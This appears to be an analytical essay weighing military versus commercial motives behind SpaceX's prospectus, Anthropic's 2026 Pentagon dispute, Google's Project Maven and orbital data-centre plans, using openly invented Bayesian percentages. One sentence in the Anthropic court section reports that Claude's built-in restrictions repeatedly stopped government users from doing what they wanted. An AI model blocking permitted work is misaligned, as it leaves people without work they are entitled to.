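A company's lack of defence contracts would be much stronger evidence against a military motive than a contract is for one, because so few mainly military companies would fail to win any. However, only the contracts make the news.

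All these percentages are invented, and nobody has counted real companies in this way. Each fact's effect depends on the ratio between its two percentages, 95 to 80 or 10 to 40, and people can reasonably disagree about those ratios. Perhaps lawyers at 30% of the mainly military companies, rather than 10%, would reserve the right as a precaution. The last row of the table would then give 47% instead of 23%, and we would have learned almost nothing from the two facts together.

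The starting odds matter as well. If you began by thinking the company was four times as likely to be mainly military as not, the table's figures would lower your estimate from 80% to 54%, and you would still think it slightly more likely that the company was mainly military. Two people who start far apart can therefore agree about every piece of evidence and still disagree about the company.

The method is easy to misuse. Ten articles about one contract count as one fact. The percentages for a second fact have to apply to companies for which the first is already true, since a company with no government work has little reason to reserve the right to put such work second. It also helps to write the percentages down before looking at what the company did, because afterwards it is tempting to decide that one's favourite explanation predicted it.

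### SpaceX's own payloads

SpaceX reserved a right much like the one in the table. It told investors that it "may prioritize our own launch payloads over additional U.S. government contracts" or other customers. Its reasons were the cost of complying with federal purchasing rules and its plan to put AI data centres in orbit.

The word "additional" means that SpaceX did not claim a right to break contracts it had already signed. Other customers would lose their places too, including satellite operators that pay commercial prices. Semafor's summary mentions only the government, which makes the passage sound more like a snub to the Pentagon than it is. SpaceX was comparing its own projects with everyone else's, so the choice was not strictly between commercial and military work.

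The money at stake is moderate, since national security launches earned SpaceX only about 4% of its revenue in 2025. SpaceX warned that the policy could slow the growth of its rocket business, harm its relations with regulators and lead to lawsuits. Trouble with regulators and lawsuits could well hurt the company more than the lost sales, since it needs a federal licence for every launch.

A company that cared mostly about military work would probably not have volunteered this passage. But SpaceX's lawyers may simply have wanted protection in case a customer sued over a delay. SpaceX may also have wanted to show the Pentagon that it has other uses for its rockets, which would help it negotiate a better price. The passage would have pleased investors too, since SpaceX was asking them to pay for orbital data centres. And the company's freedom is limited, because the Defense Production Act lets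 the government require firms to fill defence orders first.

SpaceX had not announced turning down a government launch to make room for its own satellites. It was still taking new Space Force awards around the time it published the prospectus, and national security missions fill so few of its flights that there has been room for both. Its priorities would be tested if a new rocket could not carry everything that SpaceX and the government wanted in orbit. Until then, the passage is mild evidence that the company's own projects come first. The gap between 10% and 40% probably favours the commercial explanation too much.

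SpaceX also warned investors in its prospectus that customers might see it as closely aligned with the US government or military, and that this could put off consumers, businesses and foreign governments. A company that depended on Pentagon money would have less reason to worry about losing them. But any careful lawyer would include this warning too.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better test because the company made a choice and suffered for it. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The company made versions for national security work, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

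In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on the use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, the department would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with anyone connected to the military. He also threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and make it supply Claude without the limits. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February.

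The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with the company. Agencies began to comply within hours.

The agreement was worth little to Anthropic. Even if the Pentagon had spent the whole $200 million, Anthropic would have received $100 million a year, less than 1% of what it has agreed to pay SpaceX each year for computing. The label was much more serious. Anthropic estimated that it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Companies suing for damage to their business have a reason to estimate high. In April an appeals court in Washington called the harm "relatively contained" when it refused to suspend the label, according to the Civil Rights Litigation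 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Hegseth had stated the penalty two days before Amodei refused, so Amodei's company knew roughly what it was risking, although it may have thought Hegseth was bluffing. A mainly military company would almost certainly have accepted the terms, and a company that cared only about profit probably would have too, since very few of its civilian customers would have noticed.

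### Other explanations for the refusal

Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, wrote that Anthropic was using them for public relations. A well-publicised refusal can attract customers and staff. But the two limits had been in Anthropic's Pentagon terms from the beginning, long before the dispute reached the press, and the department had given the company a top-secret clearance while they were in force. Publicity may therefore better explain the way Anthropic refused than its reason for refusing.

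The refusal may also have been a bargaining position. Amodei and Michael exchanged draft contract terms from December until 4 March, several days after the public break. That day, Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close". But Amodei had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That would be an odd tactic for someone trying to keep the contract at all costs, although the offers may have made the company look reasonable.

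Staff pressure is harder to separate from principle. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Many of its employees joined for that purpose, and some might have left if the company had given way. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their own names, which suggests that its position was popular among the engineers it wants to hire. The founders would have made the same decision whether they held the principle themselves or feared losing engineers who did.

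Anthropic also argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. That is a commercial reason as well as a moral one, because a fatal mistake could badly damage a company that sells to hospitals and banks.

The choice between "mainly military" and "mainly commercial" is too narrow for evidence like this, because the people who run Anthropic may instead hold some limits that they will not give up for either kind of customer. Suppose the three explanations start out equally likely, and that a company would refuse 5% of the time if it was mainly military, 15% if it was mainly commercial and 60% if it held such limits. After the refusal, the probabilities would be about 6%, 19% and 75%. These numbers are as invented as the earlier ones, and the comparison favours the third explanation unfairly because that explanation was made to fit the event. This is partly offset by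 the fact that Anthropic had written the limits into its terms before anyone knew there would be a fight.

Anthropic was still willing to do military work. It accepted the use of its models for cyberattacks and intelligence analysis, and in April 2026, while suing the government, it gave agencies access to Mythos, a powerful new model, for defensive cybersecurity. Its conduct shows that it put at least two of its limits ahead of military sales, but was keen to sell for most other purposes.

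### What has happened since

In May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements with other AI suppliers for its classified networks and left Anthropic out. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said about 90% of the classified AI work had moved to other suppliers, and expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) gives the same timetable.

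The agreements with the other suppliers are weak evidence of what those companies want, because both kinds of company in the table would usually sign. They may be slightly stronger evidence than they used to be, because a presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling or modifying a model that troops depend on without the government's approval. A company that signs now gives up some control over its own product, which is more than Anthropic gave up for a military customer in 2025. That control may still matter little to companies that do not expect to object to any military use.

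Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had labelled it under two laws. Judge Lin ruled in California on 27 August that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, and that the label under the older law was illegal. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the newer one, a 2018 law on supply chain security, by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case on 13 October. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree, since the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

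### Two courts on one motive

The courts disagreed about the government's motive, which makes the dispute a useful check on the methods above. Lin relied on the order of events, the language officials used, and conduct that did not fit their explanation. Nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and the penalties came a day after Amodei's statement. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance", and Trump called it "woke". In a memo dated 2 March, Michael described Anthropic as hostile and an unacceptable threat, but two days later he emailed Amodei that a deal was close. Lin also thought it strange that officials had threatened, in the same meeting, to declare the company essential and to declare it a danger.

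The judges in Washington thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation. They noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped government users from doing what they wanted (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and hostile states and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms.

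The timing is weaker evidence than Lin suggests. The penalties came a day after Amodei's statement, but also on the deadline Hegseth had set before it, so the timing can't show whether the statement or the deadline prompted them. The breadth of the first penalties is more convincing. If the department had only wanted a supplier that accepted its terms, it could have ended the contract and hired another. Barring its contractors from any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military, did nothing to get the department a better contract.

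Lin found that Michael was negotiating with Anthropic in private while Hegseth was punishing it in public. An outsider looking for a single government motive would have found the record incoherent. The same can happen in a large company, where the sales team may court the Pentagon while the founders resist it.

### Google's departure and return

Google faced a similar choice over Project Maven in 2018, but with far less money at stake. According to internal emails obtained by the press, the image-recognition contract was worth about $15 million at first and might grow to $250 million a year. Even $250 million was less than 0.2% of the 2018 revenue of Google's parent company.

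Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the project, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It then published principles in which it promised not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would continue to work with the armed forces in other areas.

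That October, Google also decided not to bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google said the work might conflict with its principles and that it lacked some of the required security certificates. Amazon and Microsoft were much stronger candidates, so Google would probably have lost and did not give up much by staying out, despite the contract's size.

By 2022 Google had a share of the Pentagon's next large cloud contract. In February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles, and two senior executives wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI. In July it won an agreement worth up to $200 million, the same size as Anthropic's. By June 2026 the Pentagon was testing Google's models, among others, to replace Claude.

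Staff pressure probably explains why Google left Maven. The company had little money at stake in the project, it needed engineers whom its rivals were keen to hire, and it acted within weeks of the protests. Concern for its reputation may have added to the pressure, since one of its own scientists had warned that weapons work would attract bad press. Google would have had less reason to drop the promise later if it had left mainly on principle. If it left because of staff pressure, we would expect it to return to military work once employees had less power. There are signs that their power did decline. In 2024, for example, Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a contract with the Israeli government.

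Google's return to defence work has other possible causes. Its cloud business had grown and was seeking government customers, its competitors were signing defence contracts, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made military work more respectable. These reasons are mostly commercial, but an executive who had come to believe that democracies needed better weapons would have behaved the same way. A mainly military company would probably have kept the Maven contract despite the resignations.

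Google's record also shows how quickly evidence of motive can go out of date. In 2019, a researcher could accurately have cited the lost contract, the published promise and the cloud bid Google didn't make. Google kept the promise for more than six years before dropping it, so it is too early to tell whether Anthropic's refusal, now nine months old, will last.

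## Orbital data centres as a test of the competing views

Orbital data centres would run AI chips on solar power and pass data between satellites by laser. Observers disagree about whether their purpose is cheap computing, missile defence or a higher share price. Companies have published plans but launched very little, so researchers can still record what each view predicts before most of the evidence arrives. They can no longer do that for Starlink or Project Maven, whose outcomes are already known.

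### The plans so far

SpaceX has by far the largest plan. On 30 January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company calling the network a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all the power of its star. The commission approved the network, now called Starmind, on 25 November. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that the satellites would measure 70 to 75 metres, about the length of a jumbo jet, and orbit between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up.

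The deadlines are generous at first and then very demanding. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. If SpaceX only just met these deadlines, it would have to launch the last 500,000 satellites at nearly 700 a day. In March 2026, after almost seven years of launches, SpaceX had a little over 9,600 Starlink satellites in orbit.

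*To ODC or not to ODC* (Christensen and Shi, 2026), an analysis for the Secure World Foundation, which promotes the sustainable use of space, lists nine such projects. Most of the figures below come from that list, which dates from May 2026.

| Project | Planned satellites | Planned orbits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Starmind | Up to 1,000,000 | Sun-synchronous and 30-degree | FCC approved it in November 2026 |
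| Starcloud | 88,000 | Dawn–dusk | Awaiting FCC approval; one demonstration satellite launched by May |
| Blue Origin, Project Sunrise | 51,600 | Sun-synchronous | Awaiting FCC approval |
| Google and Planet, Project Suncatcher | 81 in a design study | Dawn–dusk | Test satellites due from 2027 |
| Three-Body, China | 2,800 | Low-inclination and dawn–dusk | 12 satellites launched in May 2025 |

A sun-synchronous orbit passes close to the poles and keeps the same angle to the Sun all year. In the dawn–dusk version, the satellite follows the line between day and night, so its solar panels are almost always in sunlight.

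Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, is also planning a communications network called TeraWave, with more than 5,400 satellites. According to the technology site Built In, it would serve businesses, governments and homes. Project Sunrise would send its data through TeraWave, much as Starmind would use Starlink.

The computers already in orbit are tiny by comparison. Starcloud, an American start-up, trained the first AI model in space in December 2025, according to The Space Review's *Space race or space divide*. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that Axiom Space launched its first dedicated orbital data centre nodes in January. S&P Global reported in July that Kepler Communications' orbital data centre had just 44 graphics processors. More powerful equipment is on the way. On 1 December Nvidia unveiled a version of its Vera Rubin AI platform redesigned for space with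 SpaceX, according to *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026).

China's Three-Body network, a project of the company ADA Space and the state-backed Zhejiang Lab, has already run one of Alibaba's language models in orbit. Each satellite can perform over 700 trillion operations a second, according to *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a paper from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia. A single Nvidia data-centre chip of the kind standard in 2023 can do more than twice that on simple arithmetic. If the figures are comparable, the full network of 2,800 satellites would match about a thousand such chips, while a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground holds hundreds of thousands. Three-Body is therefore suited to analysing pictures in orbit but much too small to compete with the data centres that Microsoft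 and SpaceX are building on Earth.

### Sunlight and launch costs

The companies' commercial case rests on energy. A solar panel in a dawn–dusk orbit produces three to five times as much as the same panel at a good site on the ground, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by Forethought, a non-profit that researches the effects of advanced AI. The orbiting panel needs no weatherproofing, and hardly any batteries because it is in almost constant sunlight. A satellite also needs no permission from a town council and no grid connection, which a new data centre on Earth may wait years to get. Musk's xAI reportedly installed hundreds of megawatts of gas generation in Memphis to avoid such a wait, but gas turbine makers now have backlogs of several years too.

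Launching the satellites is expensive, however. Forethought estimated the cost of running one gigawatt of computing for five years on the ground and in orbit. It assumed the computing hardware would cost $25.6 billion in every case, so the totals differ only in the cost of power, cooling, buildings, satellites and launches.

| Location and assumptions | Cost over five years ($bn) |
|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | 37.6 |
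| Ground, with its own solar and gas power | 36.8 |
| Ground, off the grid with full battery storage | 42.5 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | 48.2 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg (median case) | 35.0 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | 30.3 |

Forethought puts today's launch cost at about $1,500 per kilogram, which would have to fall roughly 15-fold for orbital data centres to cost the same as those on the ground. It expects Starship, the rocket SpaceX is developing, to achieve this. A Starship costs about $90 million to build. Forethought estimates that a launch would cost about $475 per kilogram if SpaceX threw the rocket away each time, $228 if it used the lower stage ten times, and $93 if it used both stages ten times. By early 2026 SpaceX had flown Starship 11 times and reused a lower stage, but it had not yet recovered an upper stage intact. Forethought thinks orbital data centres could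 become competitive within three to five years if development stays on track, but will probably not make up a meaningful share of all computing before 2030.

Even in the median case, an orbital data centre saves only $2.6 billion, or 7%, over a grid-connected site. Forethought assumes that it would lose 9% of its computing every year because nobody can replace dead chips in orbit, so its owner would have to buy about 40% more launches and supporting equipment to compensate. This would cost about $2.7 billion, about as much as the whole saving. If chips failed twice as often as Forethought expects, a data centre on the ground would be cheaper. A company that doesn't want to wait for a grid connection could also build its own solar and gas plant, which would reduce the saving from going to orbit to $1.8 billion.

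Michael Pierce, an analyst at the consultancy Technology Strategy Partners, puts the cost of orbit much higher. In Breaking Defense's *Despite ‘peak hype,’ orbital data centers for AI not yet ready* (May 2026), he estimates that an orbital data centre costs about five times as much as one on the ground over 20 years. He explained that buildings, power systems and cooling last for decades, whereas satellites in low orbit last about five years. Both Pierce and Forethought may be right, because he was describing today's prices and Forethought was describing a future in which Starship works.

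NSDPI used a third model, which gave $135.6 billion for a gigawatt in orbit and $16.6 billion on the ground, excluding chips. Adding Forethought's $25.6 billion for chips to both figures would cut the ratio from about eight to about four, close to Pierce's estimate. The model also assumes satellites like today's Starlinks, which spend 40% of their time in the Earth's shadow. Even if launches were almost free, a gigawatt in orbit would still cost $58.9 billion with those satellites. So orbital data centres need much lighter and cheaper satellites in sunnier orbits, as well as a cheaper rocket.

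SpaceX told investors that the plan involved "significant technical complexity and unproven technologies" and might not be commercially viable, as Christensen and Shi point out. Companies routinely put warnings in a prospectus, but this one concerns the product itself and matches what outside analysts say, so it is a good reason to doubt that the profits are certain. It does not show that the project has some other purpose, since companies often bet on things that may not work. SpaceX has an extra commercial reason to make this bet, because Starship will need a lot of cargo to fly often enough to be cheap. Rivals that want to put computers in orbit may also have to buy their launches from SpaceX.

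### Computing for missile defence

Military interest in computing in space comes mainly from the need for speed. Suppose a tracking satellite takes five seconds to send a detailed image to a ground station. A long-range missile travelling at seven kilometres a second would move 35 kilometres in that time. If the satellite processed the image on board and sent down only the missile's position, the message would take a tiny fraction of a second. A defender would need this speed most against missiles that manoeuvre, because their past positions are a poor guide to where they will go next.

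In March 2026 James O'Brien, who runs the satellite communications division of US Space Command, was asked whether Golden Dome would need computing in space. "I can't see it without it," he replied, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Data Centers in Space Could Enable Golden Dome*. He is well placed to judge, but the question was about computing in space in general. A processor on each tracking satellite would meet that need without any of the networks in the table.

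Airforce Technology's *Sensor to shooter* (2026) makes the stronger claim that orbital data centres are part of the Golden Dome missile shield, and that SpaceX is building nearly every layer of it. It traces the data centres to Brilliant Pebbles, a Reagan-era plan for thousands of small interceptors in orbit. That plan is a better precedent for small processors than for data centres, because each interceptor was supposed to carry its own sensors and computer.

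The University of Virginia paper argues more broadly that the "strategic value may outweigh economic inefficiencies". If an enemy attacked the power grid, cables or data centres on the ground, computers in orbit could keep military AI running. Operators could split secret data among many satellites so that breaking into one would reveal little. A country that arrived early would also get the best orbits and radio frequencies. NSDPI admits that satellites face their own dangers, including jamming, debris and attack. The armed forces could also protect their computing by spreading it among bases or putting it underground, which would probably cost less for now.

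NSDPI thinks China is already acting on this logic. It argues that Three-Body has a mainly strategic purpose because China is not short of data centres, and cites an estimate that the country uses only 20% to 30% of their capacity. That estimate weakens the idea that China needs orbital computing to escape a power shortage. But Three-Body is too small to relieve one anyway, and processing images in orbit also has civilian uses, such as monitoring floods or crops. Much of the paper's evidence for a military purpose concerns other Chinese satellites. Even if NSDPI is right about Three-Body, that would be little evidence of Google's motives, since the Chinese state can direct companies and laboratories in ways that Washington cannot.

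### What the Pentagon has bought

Breaking Defense interviewed a dozen government and industry officials and found little firm interest in orbital data centres at the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. One expert summed up the attitude of defence customers as "If they build it, we might come." Brett Scott, a senior official at the National Reconnaissance Office, said it was still "very early days", and a senior Space Force officer called the technology "embryonic". One person in the industry said that NASA, which wants the data centres for its work on the Moon, was the only agency to have offered real support and money.

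Several interviewees thought the commercial plans were far bigger than the military needs. The Pentagon already pays for better processors on missile-warning and imaging satellites, and it might buy a few satellites that specialise in processing. Such satellites use much less power than the networks that investors are backing. One expert put the difference between what the military wants and what companies are selling at "orders of magnitude".

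This is the best evidence against a military purpose, although it has limits. Officials working on a secret project would not describe it to a reporter. Officials would also sound much like these if the Pentagon were letting companies take the early risk, as its policies now encourage. In that case, however, private investors would still be paying for the development, and the military would become a customer later.

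The publicly known military deals since May do not change this assessment much. The Space Data Network award that month was one of the satellite contracts SpaceX won shortly before its share sale. It pays for "low-latency data transport", according to Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment. In August five companies received sets of agreements worth $12 million each to connect different commercial satellites into one network (Space Systems Command's *Space Force invests in resilient multi-vendor architecture*). Both deals are for moving data, although a military data centre in orbit would need such a network.

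Chen (2026) reported in *SpaceX reportedly eyes Pentagon AI infrastructure deal* that SpaceX was also in talks with the Pentagon in July about data centre capacity worth billions of dollars. Chen did not say the capacity would be in orbit, SpaceX already has large data centres on the ground, and the talks may not have led to a deal. No military contract for an orbital data centre is known from between May and early December 2026, but small awards are easy to miss and secret ones leave no public record.

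Golden Dome may also be an unreliable customer. In *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, Waterman (2026) mentions an expected price of $1 trillion, compared with the $175 billion that Trump announced. The article also mentions partisan disputes and branding that ties the shield to Trump personally. Trump's term ends in January 2029, nearly five years before SpaceX has to launch its first Starmind satellite.

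### Whether a military buyer could be decisive

Investors and the companies themselves are the largest funders of all the American plans, as far as the public record shows. A military contract could still determine whether a nearly profitable project goes ahead. If launch prices fell only to $250 per kilogram, a gigawatt of data centre capacity in orbit would cost $10.6 billion more over five years than a gigawatt on the grid. The Pentagon would have to pay about $2 billion a year per gigawatt to close that gap, compared with the roughly $2.8 billion a year that all federal agencies together have committed to AI contracts.

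Such a payment is unlikely because the military's needs are modest. If it wanted a hundredth of a gigawatt, using orbit would cost about $100 million extra over five years. The Pentagon could easily afford that, but the money would make almost no difference to a company planning for many gigawatts.

Defence money could decide whether a small company's orbital data centre goes ahead. The consultancy Cutter describes Axiom Space's nodes as intended for both defence and commercial use. A network of a few satellites might well go ahead only because an intelligence agency had signed up, just as Iridium survived in 2000 because of the Pentagon. So the view that government contracts make marginal projects possible is more plausible for Axiom than for SpaceX or Google.

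### Share prices and orbital territory

Another explanation is that the plans exist mainly to impress investors. The timing of SpaceX's plans fits this explanation. The company applied to the FCC in January 2026, bought xAI in February, published its prospectus in May and sold shares in June. Christensen and Shi call the constellation a key element of the share offering. A rocket company with a steady satellite internet business is worth less to investors than one that might dominate the supply of computing for AI. The $75 billion sale also helped pay for SpaceX's data centres on the ground, whether or not it ever builds any in space.

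Money was easy to raise for orbital data centres. Quilty Space, a research firm, calculated for Breaking Defense that investors put $541 million into them in the first three months of 2026, compared with $197 million in all of 2025. Starcloud raised $170 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion when it had launched only one satellite. "Everybody in Silicon Valley essentially has an orbital data center plan," said Kevin Hell, whose company makes solar cells for satellites and so benefits from the enthusiasm.

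The explanation is weaker for the other large companies. Google announced its project in November 2025, before SpaceX applied, and 81 satellites are too few to matter much to the shares of a company of its size. Blue Origin is privately held. Even for SpaceX, the timing may be innocent, because a company has to raise money before it can build something very expensive.

SpaceX gave its regulator and its investors different impressions. In their applications to the FCC, the companies argued that the matter was urgent and asked for fast approval. In the prospectus, SpaceX stressed how early and uncertain the technology was. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, while optimism in a licence application carries little risk, so the prospectus might have been more cautious even if the aim was only to excite investors.

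The application may also have been a way to reserve orbits. SpaceWar, a military news site, called it "less a construction permit than a land claim", noting that SpaceX gave no launch schedule or cost estimate and asked to be excused from the usual rule requiring launches within six years. The FCC set deadlines, but SpaceX can keep its options open until 2035 by launching a single satellite. Applying cost very little compared with what the orbits would be worth if Starship made launches cheap. A company would therefore have applied whether it expected to build the network, hoped to impress investors or wanted to keep rivals out, so the application is weak evidence for any of these motives.

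The companies also asked for public help, mostly on economic rather than defence grounds. They generally wanted fast processing and waivers from rules on sharing radio frequencies. Blue Origin told the FCC that orbital data centres were "integral to economic competitiveness". When the FCC approved Starmind, its chairman, Brendan Carr, wrote that the network and its competitors would "extend America's lead in Super Intelligence". The commission said that harm to astronomy and the environment was outside its jurisdiction, so it did not weigh the American Astronomical Society's objections. The approval fits the view that talk of national rivalry helps companies get what they want, but Carr may also believe that the US is in a race.

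### What each explanation predicts

Three of the explanations lead to different satellites and different customers.

| Evidence | Mainly military | Mainly commercial | Mainly for the share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbits | Spread out to stay close to sensors and missile launch sites | Wherever sunlight is most constant | Whatever the application allows; few satellites follow |
| Satellite size | Small processors, many on tracking satellites | Very large, with huge solar panels | Large in pictures, small in tests |
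| Encryption | Government-approved equipment from the first design | Ordinary commercial encryption, with a secure version later | Left vague |
| First customers | Space Force or intelligence agencies | AI companies, including the owner's own | Partnerships with few paid orders |
| Contract dates | Military orders before the design is final | Military orders after a commercial service starts | Announcements close to fundraising, then delays |

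If a government buyer can decide whether a marginal project goes ahead, the orbits and satellites should be commercial, but the government should sign an order before the company commits its own money. If companies mainly use national security to win public help, the satellites should again look commercial, and companies should make security arguments when requesting waivers, land or loans rather than when selling to the armed forces.

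So far the orbits favour the commercial explanation. Dawn–dusk orbits are ideal for solar power but have a serious fault for spotting launches. A satellite 1,000 kilometres up can see the ground out to about 3,400 kilometres away, so a ring of dawn–dusk satellites would miss a missile leaving northern China at noon, because the whole ring would be above the line between day and night. The choice of orbit does not rule out military use, since tracking satellites elsewhere could send their data to the ring by laser in a fraction of a second.

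SpaceX also asked for orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator, which are harder to explain. Satellites there never pass north of Cairo and can spend about a third of each circuit in shadow, so these orbits are poor for solar power and not very good for watching Russia. SpaceX may need them because a million satellites would crowd the sunniest orbits.

The satellites' size supports the same view as their orbits. A satellite the length of a jumbo jet has room for the large solar panels that AI chips need. The Pentagon has recently moved towards many small satellites for missile tracking, partly because an enemy would have to destroy more of them. A large satellite is easier to see and hit, although a million of any size would be hard to destroy.

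The applications contain too little technical detail for encryption to be informative yet. Laser links do not settle the matter because they are hard to intercept and carry a lot of data, which suits both military and commercial customers. Smith lists Starmind as separate from Starshield, whereas a plan that was military from the start would more naturally have extended Starshield. SpaceX could still adapt Starmind for military use later, as it did with Starlink.

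Except for a few small projects, it is too early to judge orbital data centres by their first customers. Forethought expects them to be limited at first to running finished AI models, because the links between satellites are too slow to train large ones. NSDPI expects training to come first because it can tolerate delays. Forethought's view is more convincing, because chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data continuously, so slow links between satellites matter more than a slow link to the ground. Google is trying to solve this problem with a design that flies satellites only hundreds of metres apart. If Forethought is right, the most likely early customer for Starmind is SpaceX's own AI division, which already has users to serve.

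### Putting rough numbers on it

The method of imaginary companies, applied to SpaceX, starts with three equally likely explanations. The percentages below are invented. Each is the chance of seeing a piece of evidence if the explanation were true and the evidence listed above it had already appeared.

| Evidence about Starmind | Mainly military | Mainly commercial | Mainly for the share price |
|---|---|---|---|
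| Very large satellites, many in sunlit orbits | 30% | 80% | 70% |
| No known military contract ten months after the application | 50% | 80% | 85% |
| Still developing hardware six months after the share sale | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Resulting probability | 13% | 57% | 30% |

The second row assumes that half of the military projects would have hidden their contracts or not signed them yet. If nine in ten had done so, the probability of a mainly military purpose would rise from 13% to 22%. With the share kept at half, a reader who initially thought a mainly military purpose four times as likely as either of the others would end up putting it at 38%, just behind the commercial explanation.

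The third row is the least reliable. The hardware is the space version of Nvidia's computing platform, and unveiling it helps the share prices of both companies. If a company that cared only about its shares would have been just as likely to unveil it, the commercial explanation would fall to 46% and the share-price explanation would rise to 43%. On present evidence, it is easier to doubt the military explanation than to tell whether the project is an honest commercial gamble or a sales pitch.

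Spending that would be wasted if the network never opened would distinguish between those two explanations. For example, SpaceX could build a factory for Starmind satellites or launch dozens of working ones years before the FCC's deadlines. A paid order from an AI company that SpaceX does not own would be stronger evidence. An early order from the Space Force for most of the first satellites, with government encryption in the design, would make the military explanation plausible again. Google's test satellites, due from 2027, may provide evidence sooner, but on a much smaller scale.
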